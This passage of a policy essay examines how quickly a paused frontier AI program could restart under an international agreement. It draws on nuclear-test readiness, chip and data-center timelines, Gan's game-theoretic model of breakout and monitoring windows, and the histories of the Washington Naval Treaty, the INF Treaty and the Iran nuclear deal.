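Stockpile stewardship relies on computer models, laboratory experiments and *subcritical* tests. Scientists use explosives in subcritical tests to compress nuclear material such as plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so there is no nuclear explosion. The United States carried out 34 of them between the 1992 moratorium and May 2024, and NNSA planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The agency counts these tests among the main ways it keeps its workforce ready to test.

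The program has been much more successful than the Joint Chiefs expected in 1977. The heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of nuclear forces assess the stockpile every year, and in August 2024 the head of NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to resume testing. Stewardship has also given scientists interesting work, as underground testing did after 1963. NNSA's request for fiscal year 2026 would have raised the research budget that supports stewardship by $1.1 billion, to $4.2 billion. GAO (2026), Congress's auditing agency, counts 46 investments in science and engineering facilities in NNSA's 20-year plan.

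But keeping old weapons reliable is a different task from staying ready to test. A subcritical test gives people practice in handling plutonium and making very fast measurements underground, but not in containing or measuring a nuclear explosion. An engineer who was 30 at the time of Divider is now about 64, and a growing share of the people who would run the next American test have never run one.

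Successful simulation also weakens the case for spending on readiness. If scientists can use it to answer the questions that once required tests, the main remaining reasons to prepare for a test are an unexpected fault in a weapon and a rival's cheating, and officials can hope that neither will happen this year. NNSA has other demands on its money. Williams (2026), the agency's head, told Congress that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The agency requested $27.4 billion for all its weapons work. A larger program might help to keep skilled people, but it also gives managers more urgent work to assign them.

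### Why readiness decays

Readiness had already decayed once before the United States adopted Safeguard C. In April 1959, half a year into the informal testing halt, the Livermore laboratory complained that staying ready to test within 90 days wasted effort and money and would lead to hurried, inefficient tests. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided it could no longer justify keeping the old Pacific test site able to resume within 12 months. The AEC planned to cut the contractor staff there from 450 to 300 and the annual cost from $8.6 million to about $5 million. The Soviet Union resumed testing 19 months after the Defense Department's decision.

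Kennedy's 1962 warning drew on that experience, and the history of Safeguard C partly confirms the warning. Managers did find ways to keep crews interested. Between rehearsals, the NC-135s flew scientific expeditions around the world. In 1966, 50 Sandia scientists studied a total eclipse off Brazil, and their aircraft followed the moon's shadow at 600 miles an hour to extend their time in darkness from less than two minutes to just over three. Other flights studied the northern and southern lights from Alaska and New Zealand. Sandia says these trips gave the crews "interesting and challenging experiences" that helped them stay ready.

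Kennedy was too pessimistic about whether a government could stay ready to test for a few years, at least when its laboratories were also testing underground. He was right that people needed more to do than stand by. Expeditions with the readiness aircraft kept them flying and operating instruments together, but also made the aircraft almost a research program, which then had to be justified against other research.

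Even a well-run program eventually loses its people. Ogle, a Los Alamos scientist, was scientific deputy for the Pacific tests of 1958 and 1962 and was still receiving copies of the readiness plan in 1970. He later wrote a history of the return to testing, for which he interviewed more than 70 participants. He died in 1984. A new team can learn what its predecessors did from written records like his, but much of what makes a complicated operation work is practical judgment that people learn by doing it.

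Equipment creates a different problem because the tests a government would want to run can change during a ban. By 1968 the military wanted to test new kinds of weapons at high altitude, so the 1965 program would not have met its needs even if perfectly preserved. Planners of a standby program have to keep predicting what their government will want to do after a restart, and then pay to prepare for it.

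Budget pressure probably did the most to weaken readiness. Readiness had to be paid for every year, but it would be useful only if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, which looked less likely the longer it complied. Rehearsals were easy to cut because they were expensive and produced only confidence. When they stopped, officials also lost their best way to check whether the promised response time was realistic.

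Some of this decline was reasonable. The Soviet Union never returned to atmospheric testing, and a government that kept paying for full readiness into the 1980s would have spent a great deal on a capability it did not use. But a rival can choose when to cheat, so it could wait until the other side had sold its test equipment and then resume testing. It could follow much of the decline in published budgets and congressional hearings.

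The parts of the system that lasted longest had other uses. Sandia continued to launch rockets from Kauai for decades. The Nevada site is also still in use. On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives underground there to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The trucks, launchers and sampling rockets that existed only for a return to atmospheric testing were among the first parts to be given up.

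A reserve of AI chips would face the same pressure. Chips that run existing models during a pause have paying users, so their owners have good reason to maintain them and keep staff who understand them. Chips in cold storage would have no users and would sit in a warehouse while companies complained of a shortage. Each year, officials would have to explain why they were neither selling the chips nor switching them on.

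## How fast a paused AI program could restart, and whether that is fast enough

The American test program lost its readiness partly because much of it existed only for a return to testing. A pause on frontier AI would begin from a better position, because customers would keep using the chips, which are the most expensive part of the standby capacity, and several other parts are computer files, which do not age. Some of the capacity could grow during the pause. A quick restart is therefore more plausible than it was at Johnston Island, but a rival that cheats could also restart quickly.

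### What a restart would need

To resume frontier training, a developer needs chips, powered buildings to run them in, records of its methods and data, and staff. It also needs the *weights* of its existing models, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

Chips wear out, but estimates of how quickly differ widely. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) said a chip can train large models for 18 months to three years and do lighter work for several more. Sean Goedecke collects evidence that chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old chips in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

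A firmer figure comes from Meta's training of one of its models on a cluster of 16,384 newer Nvidia chips. In 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. TrendForce cites a calculation that, at this rate, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, or 27 percent over three years. The calculation counts every interruption as a lost chip, so the real loss is probably smaller. Even a 27 percent loss would slow a restart without preventing it.

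Old chips also fall behind new ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, measured how long after release each chip design was still used to train models among the ten largest at the time. For five recent designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Falling behind matters less in a pause, because the best models stop improving. Chips that trained the best model at the start of the pause could train an equally good one five years later, if enough of them still worked. They would be obsolete only if a rival had newer chips.

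Data centers take longest to replace. The largest sites, which draw a gigawatt of power or more, take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that once the roof is on, workers typically need another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Stored chips would therefore take months to bring into use unless a finished building were available. Keeping such a building empty would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $14 billion for non-computing expenses such as land, labor, cooling and electrical equipment.

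A restart might not need one enormous site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the cautious assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several smaller data centers with little loss of efficiency.

Model weights do not decay, and they determine where a restarted program begins. The September 2026 essay *AI breakout time* therefore proposes deleting the weights of the most capable models. Most people use those models through the developer's servers and never hold a copy, so deletion could push everyone's starting point back, but only to the best models with public weights, which the essay places six to eight months behind the leaders. Inspectors would also have trouble proving that nobody had kept a copy.

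Records of methods are just as durable, and the number of known methods grows if research continues. Harack and colleagues note that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

Staff are the part of a paused program most likely to dwindle, as they did in the test program. But AI developers have a partial substitute that weapons laboratories lacked, because existing models already speed up the development of new ones and would stay in daily use even if a company lost half its researchers. It is hard to say in advance how well those models could make up for missing human judgment about which experiments to run.

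### A reserve that nobody has to plan

Most proposals for a pause let people keep using existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests enforcing a temporary halt by making companies spend all their compute on *inference*, which means running finished models for users. Chips running inference already have power, cooling, network connections and technicians. Some lack the fast links that large training runs need, but the rest can return to training without any construction.

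Almost any pause that kept the chips running would leave countries with some capacity to restart AI development if another country violated the treaty, whether or not the treaty mentioned it. Negotiators could still decide how large this capacity grew and who could inspect it.

Without a cap, the reserve would grow quickly. The newsletter issue *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 New York Times article, which reported that the world had about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double roughly every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months.

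Plan A would deliberately add cold-storage compute to this unplanned reserve. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, says the stores should be smaller and "less scary" than the compute in use. They could also hold the weights of models that developers had made safer but less efficient, and many chips with such a model built permanently into the hardware. These chips could run the safer model but not train a new one. A country would then have a useful fallback that did little to restart a race. This fallback may well be needed, since a co-author puts the chance that an international slowdown collapses or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent.

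### Four months' notice

A government with chips and staff ready may still have to wait out the treaty's notice period for withdrawal. Finke proposes four months, the fastest data center construction time so far, so that members can leave before an outsider with enough chips finishes building one. Finke prefers this figure to the 12 months planned for the fastest gigawatt site.

Arms control treaties have set notice periods for withdrawal from three months, in New START, to two years, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that two political scientists analyzed. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict chip purchases by an outsider, and that construction does not get faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

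A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to resume four months later, on the day the outsider's data center opened. In practice it would be later than that, because somebody first has to notice the building site and work out what it is for. The member also needs to be ready to train when the notice expires. A country whose chips were already running could prepare during those four months, but one that had to build its own data center would at best finish at the same time as the outsider.

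### The response window in Gan's model

Finke compares a notice period with a construction time. A cheating member is a harder case, because it may already have the buildings. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that case mathematically. The model calculates how long an injured country has to respond and whether that is enough to make both countries want to comply.

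In the model, a leader and a follower agree to a 36-month pause when the follower is six months behind. Both stop trying to make AI more capable, but they continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes. It advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, or picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains quickly at first and more slowly as it has less left to copy.

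Gan first solves a simple version in which the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. The time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The term *δG*/*a* compares progress from diffusion with progress from the follower's own work. When it is about 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the original lead. The full model lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve, and Gan sets its parameters so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

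The leader has to restart before then. Its *response window* is

*w* = *T* − *ℓ*

where *T* is the follower's catch-up time and *ℓ* is the leader's restart delay, all in months. If *ℓ* is longer than *T*, the window is zero. The leader also has to discover the breach within the window. If the follower needs 12 months and the leader needs two to restart, a discovery in month nine is in time and a discovery in month eleven is too late.

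Gan's restart delay covers only the time until the leader is advancing again. A leader that restarts while still ahead stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the baseline, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed, so the leader can easily match it.

### Whether the leader would restart

A long window does not deter anyone if the leader would rather do nothing. Gan gives each country a score for every way the pause could end. Surviving adds 1, and sole control over what follows adds another 4. Two countries that both pause or both race split the control equally, so each can expect 3 if it survives. Developing AI subtracts 0.8, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

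| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer in time | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

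Once the leader learns that the follower has broken out, it has to choose between racing and waiting. Racing wins back a share of control but adds cost and danger. Gan shows that a restart is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*sZ* > (*c* − *k*) + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*Y*

*p*<sub>1</sub> is the risk of catastrophe when one country advances, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the risk when two countries advance, *s* is the share of control the leader would win in a race, *Z* is the value of control, *Y* is the value of survival, *c* is the cost of development and *k* is the cost of staying paused. With the baseline numbers, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The leader gains more than it loses, so the follower should expect it to restart.

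### What it costs to deter a breakout

The follower also has to expect a reasonable chance of getting caught in time. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times per month that it would expose a secret program. The chance of exposing one within *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

A cheat that gets caught in time falls back to the race score of 1.0, and one that does not gets 3.2. Compliance gives a sure 2.5, before either country pays for monitoring. Setting the gamble equal to the sure thing gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

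*m*<sub>min</sub> = *ξ*/*w*

The temptation to break out, *ξ*, is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 for every unit of *m*, so the most either will accept is

*m*<sub>max</sub> = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

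The agreement works when *m*<sub>min</sub> is no larger than *m*<sub>max</sub>. They are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If the window is shorter, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Deterrence in this sense can still leave a cheat more likely than not to succeed. With a 12-month window, the minimum monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, so a follower that broke out anyway would succeed about two times in three. The most monitoring that both countries will accept raises the chance of catching it to just under half. Holding the cheat's chance of success to one in ten would take more than three times that much monitoring. A government that only wanted to maximize its expected score might accept these odds, but one asking its legislature to trust the treaty would have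 a hard time defending them.

### How compute growth shortens the window

While both countries comply, the capability gap stays fixed, but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats in the second year has more chips than one that cheats on the first day. The table uses Gan's example of a leader that can restart instantly. The last column shows the burden on each country of enough monitoring to deter a breakout, in the same units as the scores. Neither country will accept a burden above 1.5.

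| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause. By month 24, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

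A fixed standard for detecting treaty violations would become too slow as the pause went on. If the parties design their inspections to find a secret program within a year, that is fast enough for a program that starts on the first day of the pause. But a program that starts in month 12 needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors who found it after ten months would meet the standard and still be too late.

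### Readiness against growth

Any delay in restarting reduces the time available to respond by the same amount. Gan finds that a one-month delay moves the last safe date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Each month of delay brings that date forward by about four months because the catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month the agreement lasts. This is a strong argument for keeping a paused program ready to restart.

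The table extends Gan's calculation to the construction times above. The first three rows are Gan's results. The dates in the other rows come from adding the critical window to each delay and finding the corresponding date in Gan's catch-up times.

| What the leader must do to restart | Restart delay (months) | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch running chips back to training at once | 0 | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
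| Prepare for one month | 1 | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| Prepare for two months | 2 | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Build a data center at the fastest pace so far | 4 | 10.9 | About month 4 |
| Fit out a finished building at the typical pace | 5 | 11.9 | Less than one month |
| Build the fastest planned gigawatt site | 12 | 18.9 | Never |

On these figures, chips in cold storage are of little use against a breakout unless they sit in a powered building. Chips that serve customers are a much better hedge. If the leader had to wait out Finke's four-month notice period before training, cooperation would last only until about month 4, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 12-month period would rule out cooperation from the start. A treaty that relied on the threat of resumption would need to let an injured party act as soon as it had proof.

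But readiness can only cut the restart delay to zero, while compute growth keeps shortening the catch-up time, which in Gan's model eventually approaches zero too. Two years of growth shorten the catch-up time by more than six months, whereas a leader with a two-month restart delay can save at most two months by eliminating it. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails at month 10.9 even with an instant restart, as early as it does with a two-month delay and six-month doubling.

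A government might want to add chips while its rival does not, but it would be hard to get the rival to accept a treaty that allowed this. If both sides keep building, each can restart with more computing power but has less time to respond if the other restarts. Davidson makes a similar point in the "dry tinder" argument, which is about how fast a race would go after the agreement fails, whereas Gan's result is about whether the agreement survives.

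Treating existing chips differently from future ones would resolve this conflict. Keeping existing chips in use serving customers keeps the restart delay short. Stopping further growth in compute would hold the follower's catch-up time near its starting value, because in Gan's model only growing compute shortens it. The cap on chip production that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows would therefore preserve the hedge better than a larger reserve would. Better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time, but Gan assumes that both countries stop looking for them during the pause.

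### Rivals of similar strength

The 12-month catch-up time assumes a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader. In the baseline, diffusion from the leader supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and this diffusion slows as the gap closes. A follower with more compute of its own does not slow down in the same way.

| Follower | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation holds until |
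|---|---|---|
| Baseline: own research at 13% of the leader's speed | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Own research at 27% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| Own research at 42% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |

All four followers are six months behind. Deterring the one with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline follower. At half the baseline monitoring cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, so even these two countries could start an agreement.

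If the countries are also equal in capability, a cheat moves ahead on its first day, so the window as defined so far is zero. Gan then considers how large a lead a cheat would need for it to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes nine months, cooperation holds until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. The main example fixes the window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If Gan applies the 12-month lead requirement to that breakout as well, the baseline date becomes earlier, at month 12.4.

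The United States and China today are far from equal. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead, which is close to Gan's starting gap. But Gan's baseline follower, which does research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, would have only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, because research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute. The Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Forethought's figures for compute shares before Plan A's deal give China a tenth of the American total. Ratios of 7 to 10 percent would put the follower's own research at 26 to 32 percent of the leader's speed. On Gan's figures, cooperation would then fail at around month 8 or somewhat sooner.

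Plan A would narrow the gap between the United States and China by publishing research and letting China's share of active compute rise to more than half of the American share by 2040. Plan A presents this as a benefit because it reduces the incentive to race. In Gan's model, a narrower gap also leaves each country less time to catch the other cheating.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on what each country expects from a race. Gan's baseline gives each side half the control. If the leader would instead win 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement fails at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it fails at month 2.9. A large lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it can also make the follower less willing to accept the status quo.

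### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

The 40 percent risk of catastrophe in Gan's race is lower than some supporters of a pause would estimate. In Gan's technical model, which uses risk figures from the AI Futures Project, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race from the start and 2.3 percent if both complete the 36-month pause.

If the risk were 80 percent, the leader would not respond to a breakout. With that risk and Gan's other baseline values, the left side of the restart condition falls from 1.2 to 0.4, which is less than the extra cost of development alone. The leader would be better off staying paused and hoping that the follower survived its own project. The follower can work this out too, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

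Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In the model, restarting becomes worthwhile after 6.1 months, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation holds from then until month 10.4. An agreement that relied on the threat of resumption would therefore need another deterrent for its first six months, such as sanctions or the threat of sabotage.

Lower danger creates the opposite problem. If full-speed development by one country carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, a race between two countries would carry a 28 percent risk. The leader would then restart without hesitation, but avoiding the race would be worth so little that cooperation would last only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 5.3. The threat of resumption works best when the danger is moderate, so that a race is bad enough to be worth preventing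 but not so bad that a government would refuse to join one.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The 18-month run from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, the follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time and the 75 percent risk come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and chose the cost of monitoring as an example. Halving that cost would make cooperation hold through month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent any agreement from starting.

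There is better data on compute growth, which has recently been a little slower than Gan assumes. If compute doubles every nine months instead of every six, the date given by Gan's formula for equal rivals that need a 12-month lead moves from month 12.4 to about month 17. A pause might slow construction further by making new chips less profitable, or speed it up if governments wanted insurance. Gan treats growth as fixed, which leaves out both possibilities.

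The model also assumes that a secret program benefits from the whole country's growth in compute. That fits a government that takes over its own declared data centers and somehow deceives the inspectors, but it fits a hidden project much less well. In a reply to critics in Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to Plan A, defenders of the plan estimate that even with skillful preparation, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If inspectors kept new chips out of its hands, its research capacity would stay flat and Gan's clock would stop. Good chip tracking may be as valuable for this as for catching cheats directly.

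Gan also favors the cheat by assuming that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that does nothing for the full 36 months and then restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead and its own research is slow. If reaching that milestone first is what matters, a breakout by this follower would not be decisive. Being overtaken would be a disaster only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because it allowed a crippling cyberattack.

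The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date at which the agreement fails. When Gan doubled the length of the full-speed run to 36 months, the agreement failed at month 19.1 instead of 18.9. In every variation that had two rivals, equal or unequal, and started with a window, the window was shorter after two years than at the start. It shrinks because compute is allowed to grow while the AI models stay the same, and this would hold for most reasonable inputs.

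### Ways to buy more time

The parties can lengthen the window or make the agreement hold with a shorter one. Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect in Gan's examples. A commitment by both countries to the same amount of safety research also helps. Gan's simulation gives a 32 percent reduction in risk for a 36-month pause. Applying that reduction makes cooperation more valuable, shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The parties could also tighten their deadline for detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

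*AI breakout time* proposes starting the pause from a safer position. Its model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Under the essay's proposal, a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, which it defines as systems that can improve themselves without human help or that enable biological attacks. The longer target allows for error, because governments would still have time to act if the expected three years turned out to be one. With a one-year target, they might have only four months.

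Negotiators could reach that target by limiting chips or by permitting only less capable models. In the essay's example, allowing a more capable model with a given number of chips might be about as risky as allowing a weaker model with twice as many. Its author thinks the most capable models of September 2026 already leave too little time, and would delete several of them.

Deleting its models would also slow an honest country's restart, since it would have to train them again. If its rival had deleted its models too, both would start from the same lower point and the loss would matter little, but a rival that had kept a copy would start months ahead. Limits on chips carry less of this risk, because inspectors can count chips.

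## What governments did when they believed an agreement was broken

Governments that believed an agreement was broken have taken much longer to decide what to do than the leader in Gan's model, who restarts after a fixed delay if it judges that a race would leave it better off. Real governments argued over the evidence and tried diplomacy, and sometimes they threatened to resume the restricted activity but didn't.

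### Battleships and the escalator clause

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of the London conference that was drafting a replacement. The United States, Britain and France signed the new treaty in March without Japan. They kept the 35,000-ton limit, but Japan would soon be free to exceed it, so they wanted a way to respond without abandoning the treaty.

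Under the *escalator clause*, if a country outside the treaty built or ordered an oversized ship, a signatory could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the other signatories what it planned and why, then consult them for three months about how to keep the departure small.

A separate provision of the treaty lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but the old limit would return unless Japan accepted the new one by April 1937. Japan refused. The American designers of the battleship North Carolina had planned for this by making sure the ship could carry three 16-inch guns in place of each set of four 14-inch guns, so the US Navy was able to switch before work on the hull began. Britain had the same legal right to switch, but it had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them because a change would have delayed its ships.

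By early 1938 there were rumors that Japan was building much larger battleships. On February 5 the three governments asked Japan to promise to stay within the limits. Japan refused a week later, since it had not signed the treaty. The three invoked the escalator clause on March 31, and on June 30 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

They were right, although they had no proof. Japan had begun building Yamato behind screens in November 1937. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so the new limit was still far too low to allow a comparable ship. Yamato entered service in December 1941. Iowa, the first American battleship built to the new limit, followed in February 1943, almost five years after the decision to respond.

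The escalator clause had no visible effect on Japan. It had more effect on relations among the three signatories, which accepted a new common limit instead of dropping limits altogether. Britain even said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being. The arrangement lasted until war broke out in September 1939.

An AI agreement could borrow this device. If an outsider exceeded the limit on training, members could raise their own limit by a stated amount and keep the rest of the agreement. The withdrawal clause that Finke proposes would instead release a member from the whole agreement. Three months of consultation did little harm when a battleship took about three years to build, but in Gan's baseline, a three-month delay would make cooperation fail at about month 7 instead of month 18.9.

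### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty prohibited both countries from producing or flight-testing such missiles but allowed research, so either could legally design one.

In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the program. It first flew the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited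 range. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of violations, including missile-defense launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

The Obama administration relied mainly on diplomacy, although a Pentagon official told Congress in December 2014 that new ground-launched missiles were an option. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced that it was starting research on such a missile with a conventional warhead, and Congress authorized $58 million for this and other responses. The State Department promised to stop the research if Russia returned to compliance.

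This hedge came with an explicit offer, so it tests fairly directly whether preparing to resume restricted activity can bring a violator back into compliance. Russia did not accept the offer, and it kept the missiles and went on deploying them. It did admit that the missile existed, after years of denying it, and in January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launch canister and claimed a range of 480 kilometers. But American officials had published the missile's designation in late 2017, which explains the admission at least as well as the research program does.

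The threat was weak partly because a new research program would not produce a usable missile for years. Russian leaders had also complained since 2007 that the treaty bound Russia but not its neighbors, so they may have been content to see it end. The American promise to stop if Russia complied was hard to believe because many US strategists wanted such missiles for use against China, which had never been a party to the treaty.

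President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew on August 2. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon launched a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California, that flew more than 500 kilometers. The test came quickly because engineers used a Tomahawk, a naval missile already in service, and adapted a ship's launcher. The Army received its first battery of ground-launched Tomahawks only at the end of 2022 and first sent one abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. As with nuclear tests, demonstrating the weapon took much less time than fielding a useful capability.

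Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it ended its self-declared moratorium on deploying such weapons. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes plans to buy thousands of ground-launched, intermediate-range hypersonic weapons over five years, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). By resuming this activity, the United States is gradually removing Russia's advantage, but both countries are again building the kind of weapon that the treaty abolished.

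### Iran's return to enrichment

The 2015 nuclear deal freed Iran from many sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear program. Iran had installed almost 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the deal let it enrich with 5,060 of them. President Hassan Rouhani had ruled out destroying any, so Iran moved thousands into storage at its Natanz plant. International inspectors monitored them there, and Iran could take them out only to replace broken ones.

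Each side also had an agreed way to resume what it had given up. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part". The other parties could restore United Nations sanctions through a 30-day procedure called *snapback*, which no country could veto.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran waited a year while Britain, France and Germany tried to keep trade going. On May 8, 2019, Iran announced that it would begin to exceed the limits in stages.

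| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2019 | Its stock of enriched uranium passes the cap | 300 kg |
| July 8, 2019 | It enriches to about 4.5 percent | 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | It starts using more advanced centrifuges | Small-scale research only |
| November 2019 | It enriches at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No uranium at the site for 15 years |
| January 2021 | It enriches to 20 percent | 3.67 percent |
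| April 2021 | It enriches to 60 percent, close to weapons grade | 3.67 percent |

Iran took the early steps quickly because it had kept the equipment in storage. In the autumn of 2019, technicians reinstalled two groups of 164 advanced centrifuges that had been stored under the deal. Iran had less success restoring the parts of the program it had given up more completely. It had filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete, and the reactor never ran.

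Iran said it would reverse every step if the other parties delivered the promised economic benefits. European governments could not persuade companies to risk American penalties, so Iran gained little from its first steps. Talks on an American return to the deal began in April 2021 and nearly succeeded in 2022. Iran's growing program made those talks more urgent, but Joe Biden had offered to rejoin the deal during his 2020 campaign, before Iran enriched uranium to 20 or 60 percent. Iran may therefore have gained less from resuming restricted activity than it seems.

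Iran's escalation also made the 2015 deal harder to restore. Iranian engineers learned to run better centrifuges, and they would have kept that knowledge even if Iran had put the machines back in storage. Under the deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. By early 2023, a Pentagon official estimated that it would need about 12 days. Each step Iran took to increase the pressure gave its opponents more reason to doubt that the 2015 limits would be enough.

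By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the inspectors' usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback process, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Iran still belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026, when the Arms Control Association discussed what would happen if it withdrew.

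The three European governments justified snapback by citing Iran's breaches, which Iran had justified by citing the American withdrawal. The deal let each side present its resumption of sanctions or nuclear work as a lawful response to the other's actions, and it had no neutral body that could settle who was right.

### The order to test "on an equal basis"

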